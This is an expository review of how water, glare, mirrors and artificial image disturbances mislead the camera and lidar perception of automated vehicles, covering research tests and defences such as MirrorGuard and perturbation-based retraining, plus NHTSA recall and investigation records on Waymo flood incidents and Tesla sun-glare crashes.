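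One detector's confidence depended on the type of light. With a blue light, it was 0.9 or more in about 90% of frames, but with a red and blue light, it was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. Darkness made the effect worse. In a series filmed from 5 m away as night fell, the lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

Feldman and colleagues propose a remedy called Caracetamol. It passes each image through a network that removes flare, then through a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector runs in parallel, so none of its detections are lost. The table gives average confidence on real videos of emergency vehicles and lets us separate the effects of the flare filter and the retraining.

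| Detector | Original | Flare filter only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The filter alone didn't help any of the detectors. Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and the filter. For both of these detectors, the remedy helped the lowest scores more than the highest. The share of YOLOv3 detections scoring above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the threshold the car uses. These measures don't count false alarms, which might also increase when a detector reports cars more readily.

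The filter takes about 5 milliseconds per image, so speed isn't a serious obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that developers can train only for disturbances they already know about, as with the runway failure detector.

### How mirrors mislead lidar

*Lidar* measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. If a pulse comes back after a time Δ*t*, the distance is *d* = *c*Δ*t*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. This assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line both ways. A mirror breaks the assumption in two ways:

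- It can send the pulse off in a direction from which nothing returns, which leaves a gap in the data.
- It can send the pulse to another object, from which it returns by way of the mirror. If the mirror is 6 m away and the object is 4 m from the mirror, the lidar reports a point 10 m away, straight through the mirror. Many such points form a *phantom*, a copy of the object in a place where there is none.

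In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects outdoors with a lidar on the roof of a real vehicle. A mirror in front of a 50 cm traffic cone made the cone disappear from the data at all four angles they tried. An opaque board would also have hidden the cone, but the board itself would normally appear as an obstacle, whereas with the mirror the road looked clear in the data. In the other tests, the vehicle drove towards mirrors at up to 8 km/h, and phantoms appeared in every trial. Larger mirrors produced denser phantoms, and the largest, at about 0.6 m², produced one roughly the size and shape of a vehicle. In tests with Autoware, a complete driving system, phantoms caused unnecessary emergency braking.

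Yahia and colleagues list windows, glossy vehicles and wet roads among the surfaces that reflect lidar pulses like a mirror. A puddle should produce much weaker phantoms than silver-backed glass. For a lidar 2.2 m above the road, Fresnel's equations give a reflectance of about 27% for water 10 m ahead. The pulse reflects off the water on the way out and again on the way back, so only about 0.27², or 7%, of the light survives both reflections. At 20 m, about 26% survives both. The phantom would also appear below the road surface, where software can more easily reject it. Gaps in the data are probably the more common problem, because many pulses bounce forward off the water and never return.

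### What MirrorGuard removes

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) present a filter that removes phantoms before other software uses the data. It looks for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors, then checks the points that seem to lie behind them. Such points are suspect because a real object behind an opaque mirror can't return a pulse. Phantoms also tend to be dim because the light reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a share *ρ* of the light, only *ρ*² remains. The filter removes a group of points if this evidence persists over several scans.

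On nine recordings from Yahia and colleagues' tests, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantoms. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points. On the three recordings with the largest mirror, a phantom lay in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans without the filter and in one scan with it. All nine recordings come from the same test site, so they can't show how the filter would perform on other streets.

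In closed-loop tests in CARLA, Autoware stopped for a phantom in all 20 runs without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. In five further runs without the filter, a car following behind hit the stopped vehicle every time. With the filter, there were no such collisions. The filter holds back suspicious points for about 0.7 seconds while it checks them, and at 30 km/h the vehicle travels 6.1 m in that time. On the real recordings, the filter held back only about 5% of each scan.

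Bouferroum and colleagues don't try to recover objects that a mirror hides, and they leave wet roads and glass façades to future tests. The filter would probably miss phantom objects reflected in a puddle, because it discards the ground before it looks for mirrors and accepts only nearly vertical surfaces.

### Does a second kind of sensor solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of sensor as a defence against reflected light, and there is a good physical case for this. Lidar supplies its own light, so the edge of a shadow doesn't register as an object, and a skid mark has no height for lidar to measure. Flashing lights don't change the distance to a parked fire engine, so a working lidar could plausibly have filled the gaps that Feldman and colleagues found in camera detections.

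Lidar helps less with lane lines because they are flat. The software has to find them from the strength of the returning light, which water or rubber on the paint can also change.

The benefit also depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100, and the car brakes if either detects something. If their misses are independent, both miss about one obstacle in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, both miss about one in 200. The car also brakes for false alarms from either sensor. Braking only when both sensors detect something reduces false alarms, but then the car fails to brake if either sensor misses the obstacle.

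A mirror can mislead a camera and a lidar in the same way, because visible light and laser pulses obey the same law of reflection. A camera that faces the mirror sees the reflected car in the same direction as the lidar's phantom, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the car is there, although the camera may also show the mirror's frame. A thermal camera could expose some phantoms because they lack a heat signature, but Bouferroum and colleagues note that warm surroundings, rain and dirt on the lens make this method less reliable. They also cite a 2021 study of objects designed to evade detection by both cameras and lidar.

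The little evidence from complete vehicles is not very encouraging. Automatic emergency braking didn't prevent any of the ten collisions in Sato and colleagues' real-car trials. Feldman and colleagues could not explain why the radar in the Teslas had not detected the parked emergency vehicles. One plausible explanation is that the radar did register them but the software discarded the readings. Driver-assistance software often filters out radar returns from stationary objects because signs and bridges produce so many of them.

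## Disturbances injected into a moving car

Software can add a disturbance to a car's sensor data while the car drives down a real street. The road, the steering and the parked cars are then real, and only the disturbance is artificial. Lambertenghi and colleagues did this in their Volkswagen, a Passat. They gathered 72 disturbances from earlier research, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar, and put them through tests at three levels:

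1. Offline, they applied each disturbance to a 128-second recording of 3,840 camera images and 640 lidar scans.
2. In the *hardware-in-the-loop* test, they replayed recorded data on the car's own computers and timed how long each disturbance took to apply.
3. In the *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, they altered the live data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h.

The street was 450 m long, with three curves and parked cars jutting into the lane. It had no lane markings, so the car had to find a drivable corridor.

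Two systems took turns driving. In the camera system, a neural network based on the DAVE-2 design turned each image into a steering command. It had trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives on this street. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, removes the ground from each scan, groups the remaining points into objects and plans a path around them. The grouping follows fixed geometric rules, so the lidar results aren't strictly about learned perception.

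Offline, the researchers measured how much each disturbance changed the network's steering command, or what share of the lidar's detections remained. On the road, they recorded how far the car got and how it failed. They also measured its distance from the path of three undisturbed drives and its *jitter*, the average change from one steering command to the next. They started each disturbance at its highest severity and lowered it by one level only after a failure.

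### Which disturbances ran fast enough

A new camera image arrives about every 33 milliseconds and a new lidar scan every 200, so a disturbance has to be applied before the next one arrives. Rain, fog, zoom blur, Poisson noise and phase scrambling took too long to apply to camera images; fog took 288 milliseconds per image. The car therefore never drove with artificial rain or fog in its camera images, although these are two of the more obvious conditions to test.

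Eleven lidar effects were also too slow for live use. One snow simulation needed 36 seconds per scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote quick substitutes in which a point at distance *d* survives with probability *e*^(−*αd*), where *α* sets the severity. With *α* = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 m and 37% at 50 m. The software also adds false points close to the car to imitate reflections from water drops or snowflakes.

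The substitutes take under 2 milliseconds, but they aren't equivalent to the slow versions. With the quick fog, the lidar system kept 77% of its detections on average, compared with 88% and 95% for the two slower fogs. On the road, the quick fog caused a collision at every severity, and a more physically realistic fog might not have.

### What happened on the street

Of the 36 camera effects that ran fast enough, 15 caused a failure at one or more severities. With the other 21, the car finished even at the highest severity. In the table, understeer means the car turned too little in a bend, and oversteer means it turned too much.

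| Camera effect | Average squared steering error offline (radians²) | Largest single deviation offline | Result in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 367° | understeer at severities 3–5 |
| Frost | 1.11 | 303° | oversteer at 2, collision at 3–5 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | 217° | finished at 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 0.65 | 170° | finished at 5 |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 227° | erratic start at 4 and 5 |
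| Darkening | 0.56 | 300° | understeer at 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | oversteer at 3–5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | oversteer at 3–5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | oversteer at 5 |

An erratic start means the steering command swung so sharply between consecutive images that the run couldn't begin. Sun glare disrupted the driving about halfway along the route.

The angles are those of the steering wheel, and average errors can hide large deviations in them. For 40 of the 41 effects, the steering command changed by at least 60° on at least one image in the recording. With altered white balance, the average squared error did not exceed 0.03 at any severity, but the largest deviation was 61°.

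Even the average errors are more serious than they look. Glass blur's 0.23 corresponds to a typical error of √0.23 = 0.48 radians, or 27° at the steering wheel. If the front wheels turn 1° for every 15° of steering wheel and the axles are 2.8 m apart, the car follows a curve with a radius of about 88 m. At 20 km/h, it drifts 0.2 m sideways in one second, 0.7 m in two and 1.6 m in three if the error keeps the same sign.

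The car sometimes drove poorly even when it finished. With glass blur, at the severity where the car finished, its average distance from the reference path was 1.29 m, the largest of any camera effect. With histogram equalisation, the car finished at severity 5, but its jitter was 13.1, compared with 2.7 for the smoothest effect.

The lidar system did worse. Sixteen of its 20 usable disturbances caused a failure, usually a collision, and six did so at every severity. In the runs that finished, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m, but it sometimes lost parked cars for a few scans. At five scans a second, a 94% detection rate over ten seconds allows three missed scans in a row, during which the car travels more than 3 m. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that such gaps caused many of the collisions.

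### How well the recordings predicted the failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that offline results give only limited guidance. The lack of overlap between the five worst combinations offline and the five worst on the road is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. Each combination was run only once, so its failure rate seems to be either 0 or 100%. The results table lists 36 failed camera runs, and if they all tie for worst, any choice of five is arbitrary.

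A simpler count is kinder to offline testing. Eight camera effects had an average squared error above 1.0. Two of them were too slow for the car, and the other six all caused failures. Of the 30 usable effects with smaller errors, nine caused failures. A large offline error was therefore a reliable warning on this street, while a small one left a risk of about 30%. (The threshold of 1.0 is convenient, since raindrops, at 0.80, did no harm. Someone who had to choose it in advance might have done less well.)

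For lidar, results on the recordings predicted driving failures less well. One method of randomly thinning the points removed 26% of detections on average, yet the car finished at the highest severity. Impulse noise removed under 4%, but the car failed at all three severities. The rank correlation with failures was 0.40 for lost detections and 0.19 for errors in the objects' positions, a value that could easily be due to chance.

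Failures also depended on location. Camera failures clustered at five spots, three of them in the middle of the route, where oversteer, understeer and collisions occurred close together. Lidar failures clustered near the start. An effect that is harmless on a straight can be serious in a bend, and averaging over a whole recording hides this difference.

### Why an overlay is a poor substitute for a puddle

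These tests apply every camera effect to the image, not to a fixed place on the road. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes the software library that produces the effects. For moving effects such as smoke or glare, the library takes a clip filmed against a green screen, makes the green transparent and lays the rest over each camera image. For drops on the lens, it moves each drop slightly from one image to the next. The suite includes splatter, dotted lines and zigzags, but no skid mark or puddle fixed to the ground.

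A puddle on the ground behaves quite differently in the image. With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a 60° view spread over 800 pixels, a puddle 1 m square covers about 80 pixels when its near edge is 20 m ahead, 600 at 10 m and 4,400 at 5 m. Each time the distance halves, the puddle's width in the image roughly doubles and its height roughly quadruples. At 20 km/h the car takes 2.7 seconds to go from 20 m away to 5 m away, and the puddle leaves the image soon afterwards.

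An overlay is the harsher test in one respect, because it affects the whole run, including bends, and gives the car no undisturbed stretch on which to recover. A car that understeers after half a route of constant glare might well get through three seconds of it.

In other respects an overlay is too easy a test. A patch that sits still in the image, or drifts without regard to the road, doesn't move as a kerb or lane line would. A skid mark does, so software that checks whether a line moves consistently from image to image would accept it. If the car veers left, a skid mark also shifts to the right in the image, which may increase or reduce the network's error. An overlay lacks this feedback because its position doesn't depend on where the car is heading.

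This may be why dotted lines and zigzags had so little effect. Their average squared errors were 0.08 and 0.02, and the car finished with both at severity 5. The library scatters these lines across the image without perspective, and this network had learned to drive on a street without lane lines, so the result doesn't justify dismissing the risk from a long tyre mark on a road with lane lines.

An overlay is the right model for some real disturbances, such as mud on the windscreen and drops on the lens, which travel with the camera. Sun glare is an intermediate case, because it keeps its position in the image on a straight road but moves across it in a bend.

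Researchers could probably run the missing test on the Passat. Its positioning system is accurate to about 2 cm, so software could calculate where a mark at a chosen spot should appear in each image and draw it there. A dark tyre mark would be fairly easy to draw within 33 milliseconds. A puddle would be harder, because the software would also have to determine what the puddle reflects.

### The same effects in two simulators

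Before the road tests, members of the same group had tried the library in simulation. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 effects on a lane-keeping network in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They ran each effect 50 times per simulator, on ten roads at five severities. Without disturbances, the car finished every road.

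| Effect | Finished in Udacity | Finished in Donkey Car | Result in the Passat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False colour | 24% | 82% | collision at severities 3–5 |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | finished at 5 |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% | finished at 5 |
| JPEG compression | 66% | 98% | oversteer at 3–5 |
| Splatter | 58% | 66% | erratic start at 4 and 5 |
| Pixelation | 96% | 98% | oversteer at 5 |

Neither simulator's results reliably predicted those from the other simulator or the real car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulators to physics, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. But each simulator also had its own trained network, and two networks can be sensitive to different things even on the same road.

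In a newer feature of the library, an automated search moves up and down a ranking of effects to find worse failures. Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 effects by the harm they did in 2,450 simulated runs, again in Udacity and Donkey Car. The search works only if the ranking roughly holds for the system under test, but snow and contrast swap places between the two simulators.

The severity levels are also based on human judgement. Three people increased each static effect until they could no longer tell how to drive from the image, and severity 5 lies just below that point. Severity 5 is therefore about equally hard for a person across effects, but it may be much harder or easier for a network. It also does not indicate how often such conditions occur.

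### Retraining with artificial disturbances

The library may be more useful for training than for predicting failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of every training image, with a random effect at a random severity, and trained the network further on the originals and copies. They then had the old and new networks drive the full street under real disturbances, three times each.

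| Condition | Old network, runs finished | Retrained network, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, the old network finished one of 12 runs and the retrained one finished all 12, a difference that is not plausibly due to chance. In sun glare, two of the old network's runs ended in a collision before the car had covered 15% of the route.

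The wet-ground result is the most relevant to puddles but also the least certain. If the two networks were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three of the retrained network's runs one time in five. The library contains no wet road, however, so any gain on wet ground came from practice on other effects.

Retraining did not visibly worsen the car's driving in ordinary conditions. Its average distance from the reference path fell from 1.18 to 1.02 m, and its jitter from 0.64 to 0.44. Lambertenghi and colleagues don't describe a control network that trained for just as long on unaltered images, so extra training may account for part of the improvement. Both networks drove only on the street where they had trained, though in a different season.

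In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests in the Udacity simulator, retraining raised the share of roads finished from 42% to 78% in rain, from 14% to 57% in fog and from 64% to 78% in ordinary conditions. But in ordinary conditions jitter also more than doubled, from 2.32% to 5.20%. In simulation they measured jitter from the car's sideways movement and counted it only on finished roads, so the retrained network's figure includes some roads the original network did not finish. Those roads are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The percentages fit nine finished roads before retraining and eleven after, and the two extra roads would need a jitter of about 18% each to account for it.

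The training data may explain why the simulated car became less smooth and the real one didn't. In the simulator, the old network drove on new roads under disturbance while a conventional controller recorded what it would have done. The examples therefore included positions far from the lane centre, which need a firm correction. The Passat's network was trained on altered copies of ordinary drives and had fewer such corrections to imitate.

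### Disagreement between models as a warning

All these tests require the right answer, or at least the answer for a clean image, and a car that meets a real puddle has neither. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, tried a measure that works without them. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), they gave the same images to five object detectors and used the standard deviation of the detectors' confidence scores as a sign of how sensitive perception was to the conditions.

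The task was to recognise a stop sign in time. The distance a car needs to stop, in metres, is

*sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*),

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, this gives about 26 m on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). Perception passed if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came that close, and then stayed there.

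Across about 2,000 CARLA scenes, fog and poor light degraded detection the most. In one rainy night-time scene, an ambulance partly hid a sign. Average confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 m, fell to 0.55 at 14 m and reached 0.75 only at 13 m, while the detectors disagreed strongly.

The simulated scenes are weaker evidence about water and glare than their labels suggest. CARLA's rain setting adds puddles, falling rain and drops on the lens together. Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry stopping distance of about 26 m for the rainy scenes, so a perception system could pass at half the distance a car would need to stop on a wet road. In the scene they describe as severe sun glare, the sun is 10° below the horizon.

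The method has a more basic limit, which is that the detectors can agree when they are all wrong. This happened in one of two drives with a real camera, a human driver and a pedestrian partly hiding the sign. At 10 mph, average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 m from the sign, and the detectors disagreed sharply, as intended. At 25 mph, all five barely detected the sign at the stopping distance of 19 m, so their standard deviation was close to zero.

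This follows from the formula. If three detectors output 0.9 and two output 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, but if all five output 0, it is 0. High disagreement is a reason for caution, but low disagreement is reassuring only when confidence is also high. Even then, all five detectors can make the same mistake. These five were all trained on the same photographs. The five copies of the runway network that Chakraborty and colleagues compared also agreed on wrong estimates.

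### A robot that remembers what misled it

A single system can also monitor its own uncertainty, as Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Don't Fool Me Twice* with a wheeled robot that works out its position by tracking visual details between images. They hung plain bedsheets near the turns of a narrow corridor, which left the camera few details to track, and placed bright torches to dazzle the infrared depth sensor. Unlike the Passat's overlays, the sheets and torches stayed in place while the robot moved past them.

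When the robot's uncertainty about its position exceeds a limit, a vision-language model identifies a likely cause from the images. The software stores what the cause looks like and fits a smooth curve to how the uncertainty falls with distance from it. The next time the robot sees something similar, it plans a path that keeps that surface from filling its view.

With the bedsheets, this cut the average time the robot spent with a poor position estimate from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds. The times varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 seconds, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance if each average covers 40 runs. The averages leave out unsuccessful runs, which may have included the worst errors. For the torches, Ravie and colleagues show a demonstration but report no comparable figures.

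The method doesn't help when an estimate is confidently wrong, a limitation it shares with the low-confidence switch that Jiao and colleagues proposed for OpenPilot. The cause of the disturbance must also be visible. Ravie and colleagues note that the method might have to learn from a "wet floor" sign instead of the puddle itself, and roads rarely have such signs. Finally, the robot learns only after a disturbance has misled it once, which is acceptable at walking pace in a corridor but much less so for a car beside a row of parked vehicles.

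## What deployed vehicles show

Companies with cars on public roads also learn from disturbances that have already misled a vehicle, and in the United States some of this information becomes public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. Its files concern real water and sunlight rather than rendered scenes or image overlays. However, the companies supply most of the facts and can ask NHTSA to keep some of them confidential.

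### A recall over flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into Salado Creek, according to the Miami Herald. Nobody was in the car.

Waymo gave its account in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo defined the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that could be impassable.

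The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, so the number reflects the size of the fleet, not how often its cars drove into water. The filing describes only the San Antonio event.

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures keep cars away from water but don't change what a car does when it reaches some. NHTSA noted in its 11 May reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the permanent remedy was still in development, and told Waymo to describe it in an amended filing. Waymo also promised "additional software safeguards", according to Insurance Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis*.

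Weather rules work only if someone predicts the flooding. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that on 20 May, a month after the interim fix, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Footage showed a car in water almost up to its headlights. The Miami Herald also describes a newspaper reporter's ride in Atlanta in which the Waymo repeatedly tried to get through flooded streets.

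Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) puts the total at six cities by 25 May. AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* links the Texas pauses partly to storms forecast for the coming weekend, so the number of paused cities isn't a count of failures.

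### Seeing water, judging its depth and deciding to stop

A car that drives into a flood may have missed the water, misjudged its depth or chosen the wrong response. According to Waymo, the car in San Antonio detected the water, so a better puddle detector would not have prevented the accident. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the car misjudged the depth. But a car can stop for water that might be too deep without knowing the depth, so the decision to keep going was at least part of the failure.

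The depth of water on a road is hard to judge from the distance at which a car has to start braking. A car at 40 mph on wet asphalt needs about 84 m to stop, including a one-second reaction time, according to the formula Vassilev and colleagues used. For a camera 2 m above the road, Fresnel's equations show that flat water 84 m ahead reflects about 86% of the light that falls on it. At 15 mph the car needs only 16 m, and water at that distance reflects about 47%. Slowing down for a better look is therefore sensible, as long as the car then stops if the depth is still unclear, since floodwater is often too muddy to see the road beneath it even close up.

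A map of the road's height could help estimate the depth of standing water, because the water's surface is level. If the edge of the water touches the road at a height of 10.2 m and the lowest point of the dip is at 9.8 m, the water there is 0.4 m deep. This wouldn't work as well for a fast current, because its surface can slope and it can push a car sideways in shallower water.

A car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind. In simulated tests of the MirrorGuard filter, every time the test vehicle braked for a phantom, a following car hit it. Waymo doesn't explain why its cars slowed instead of stopping, but the risk of a rear-end crash is a plausible reason, and it would fit with a defect confined to faster roads.

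### The San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026

Seven months after San Antonio, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of 18 November, Waymo's cars caused trouble mostly by stopping. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from manholes. Two lanes were flooded, and the car blocked one of the few that other drivers could still use. A witness who filmed it called that lane the shallowest.

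A passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo that had pulled over more than ten times when it reached flooded streets. He could no longer reach the company's support staff. Another Waymo was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard, according to an entry in an online register of incidents, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 am. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet.

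| Event in 2026 | Did the car detect the water? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | Yes, according to Waymo | Slowed and drove in |
| Atlanta, 20 May | Unknown | Drove in and got stuck |
| Oak Street, 18 November | Very probably | Stopped in a passable lane |
| Passenger's ride, 18 November | Very probably | Pulled over more than ten times |
| Bayshore Boulevard, 18 November | Unknown | Became disabled |

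Waymo may well have made its cars more cautious since April, but these events don't establish that. The recall concerned faster roads, and the cars that stopped in November were on city streets, where the old software might have stopped them too.

Nor is it obvious that the car on Oak Street made the wrong choice. Suppose *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm from driving into deep water, and *B* the harm from stopping when the water is shallow. A car that weighs only these two harms should stop if

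*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If *L* is 100 times *B*, the car should stop whenever *p* is above about 1%. If stopping would block one of the last open lanes in a traffic jam, *B* might be ten times as large, which raises the threshold to about 9%. The best response therefore depends on the traffic behind the car as well as the water in front, so a car that recognises the water perfectly can still choose the wrong response. Where there is room, pulling out of the lane before stopping would reduce *B*.

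A storm also affects many cars at once, which can overwhelm the people meant to help them. Waymo had seen this during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

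Invented numbers can illustrate how such a backlog forms. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needed a two-minute check once every ten hours, the checks would keep three or four people busy. If each car instead needed a check every nine minutes, roughly the rate at which the passenger's car pulled over, the company would need about 220 people. Staffing for the average day assumes that cars get into difficulty independently, but a flood can affect many of them at once.

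Pausing the service in advance avoids this. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo had done so the previous December, telling customers the reason was a flash flood warning. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that it did so again from 4 am on 23 November 2026, citing forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel.

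### Sun glare and Tesla's cameras

The main federal investigation into glare concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

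NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In March 2026 the agency closed the first stage and moved to an *engineering analysis*, the stage that comes before it can seek a recall.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
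| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |

NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The one person killed was a pedestrian in Arizona, on 28 November 2023. According to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 71-year-old Johna Story had got out of a car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. A Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed. Tesla settled with her family in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

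NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document for the first stage, found that FSD had failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is of little use, because a car at 65 mph covers about 73 m in 2.5 seconds, the reaction time that Sato and colleagues took as average. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

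In those crashes, therefore, the cameras or the software missed the vehicle, and the system that should have detected the poor visibility warned too late or not at all. Vehicle detection and visibility monitoring depend on the same cameras, so glare can disable both at once. The runway failure detector that Chakraborty and colleagues built could fail in the same way, because it uses the same images as the network it monitors.

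Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal Arizona crash and one day after reporting the death to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is weak evidence for the update, since affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway.

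On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also described a more basic remedy, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means the network uses the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture, it could preserve faint contrasts that processing would discard. It can't recover anything where glare has saturated the sensor.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the points that outsiders would most like to settle:

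- How the photon-counting feature works, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash.
- How often the visibility software was right and wrong in tests, and how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust.
- Why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.
- The background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras alone.

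The title of that last document is not test evidence that radar would help, and radar didn't prevent the earlier Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles.

NHTSA also asked about differences between Tesla's disclaimers and its advertising. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But when someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". This contradiction matters for safety because the human driver is the fallback, and a driver who believes Musk's reply has less reason to watch the road when the sun is low.

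Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crash details, the photon-counting tests and the papers on "Radar Saves Us".

### False braking and misread markings

A car that brakes too readily for glare or a reflection is dangerous too. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. The runway failure detector involved the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

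In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers described sudden slowing at highway speed, apparently at random. The complaints suggest false braking, but a driver who sees nothing on the road can't tell whether the software reacted to a shadow, a bridge or a fault in the car.

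Crash reports can be just as uninformative. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. False braking could explain this, but so could a breakdown or a system that stopped because the driver didn't respond. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public files. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same difficulty with redacted records.

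A 2020 investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board is more informative about misread markings. It examined a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in which Tesla's older Autopilot system steered a car into the paved wedge between two diverging highway lanes, where it hit a barrier. The board attributed the steering to the system's limitations and also blamed the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. The painted lines on either side of such a wedge look much like the edges of a lane. The crash therefore resembles the case in which Chakraborty and Bansal's network followed a runway marking off the tarmac, although the lines in Mountain View were ordinary road markings, not leftovers from repairs.

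Waymo has had repeated trouble in construction zones, which often have leftover markings. Its July 2026 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible reasons why its cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones. They may fail to recognise the zone, which is a perception failure, or they may give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a decision failure. The filing does not mention markings in either reason.

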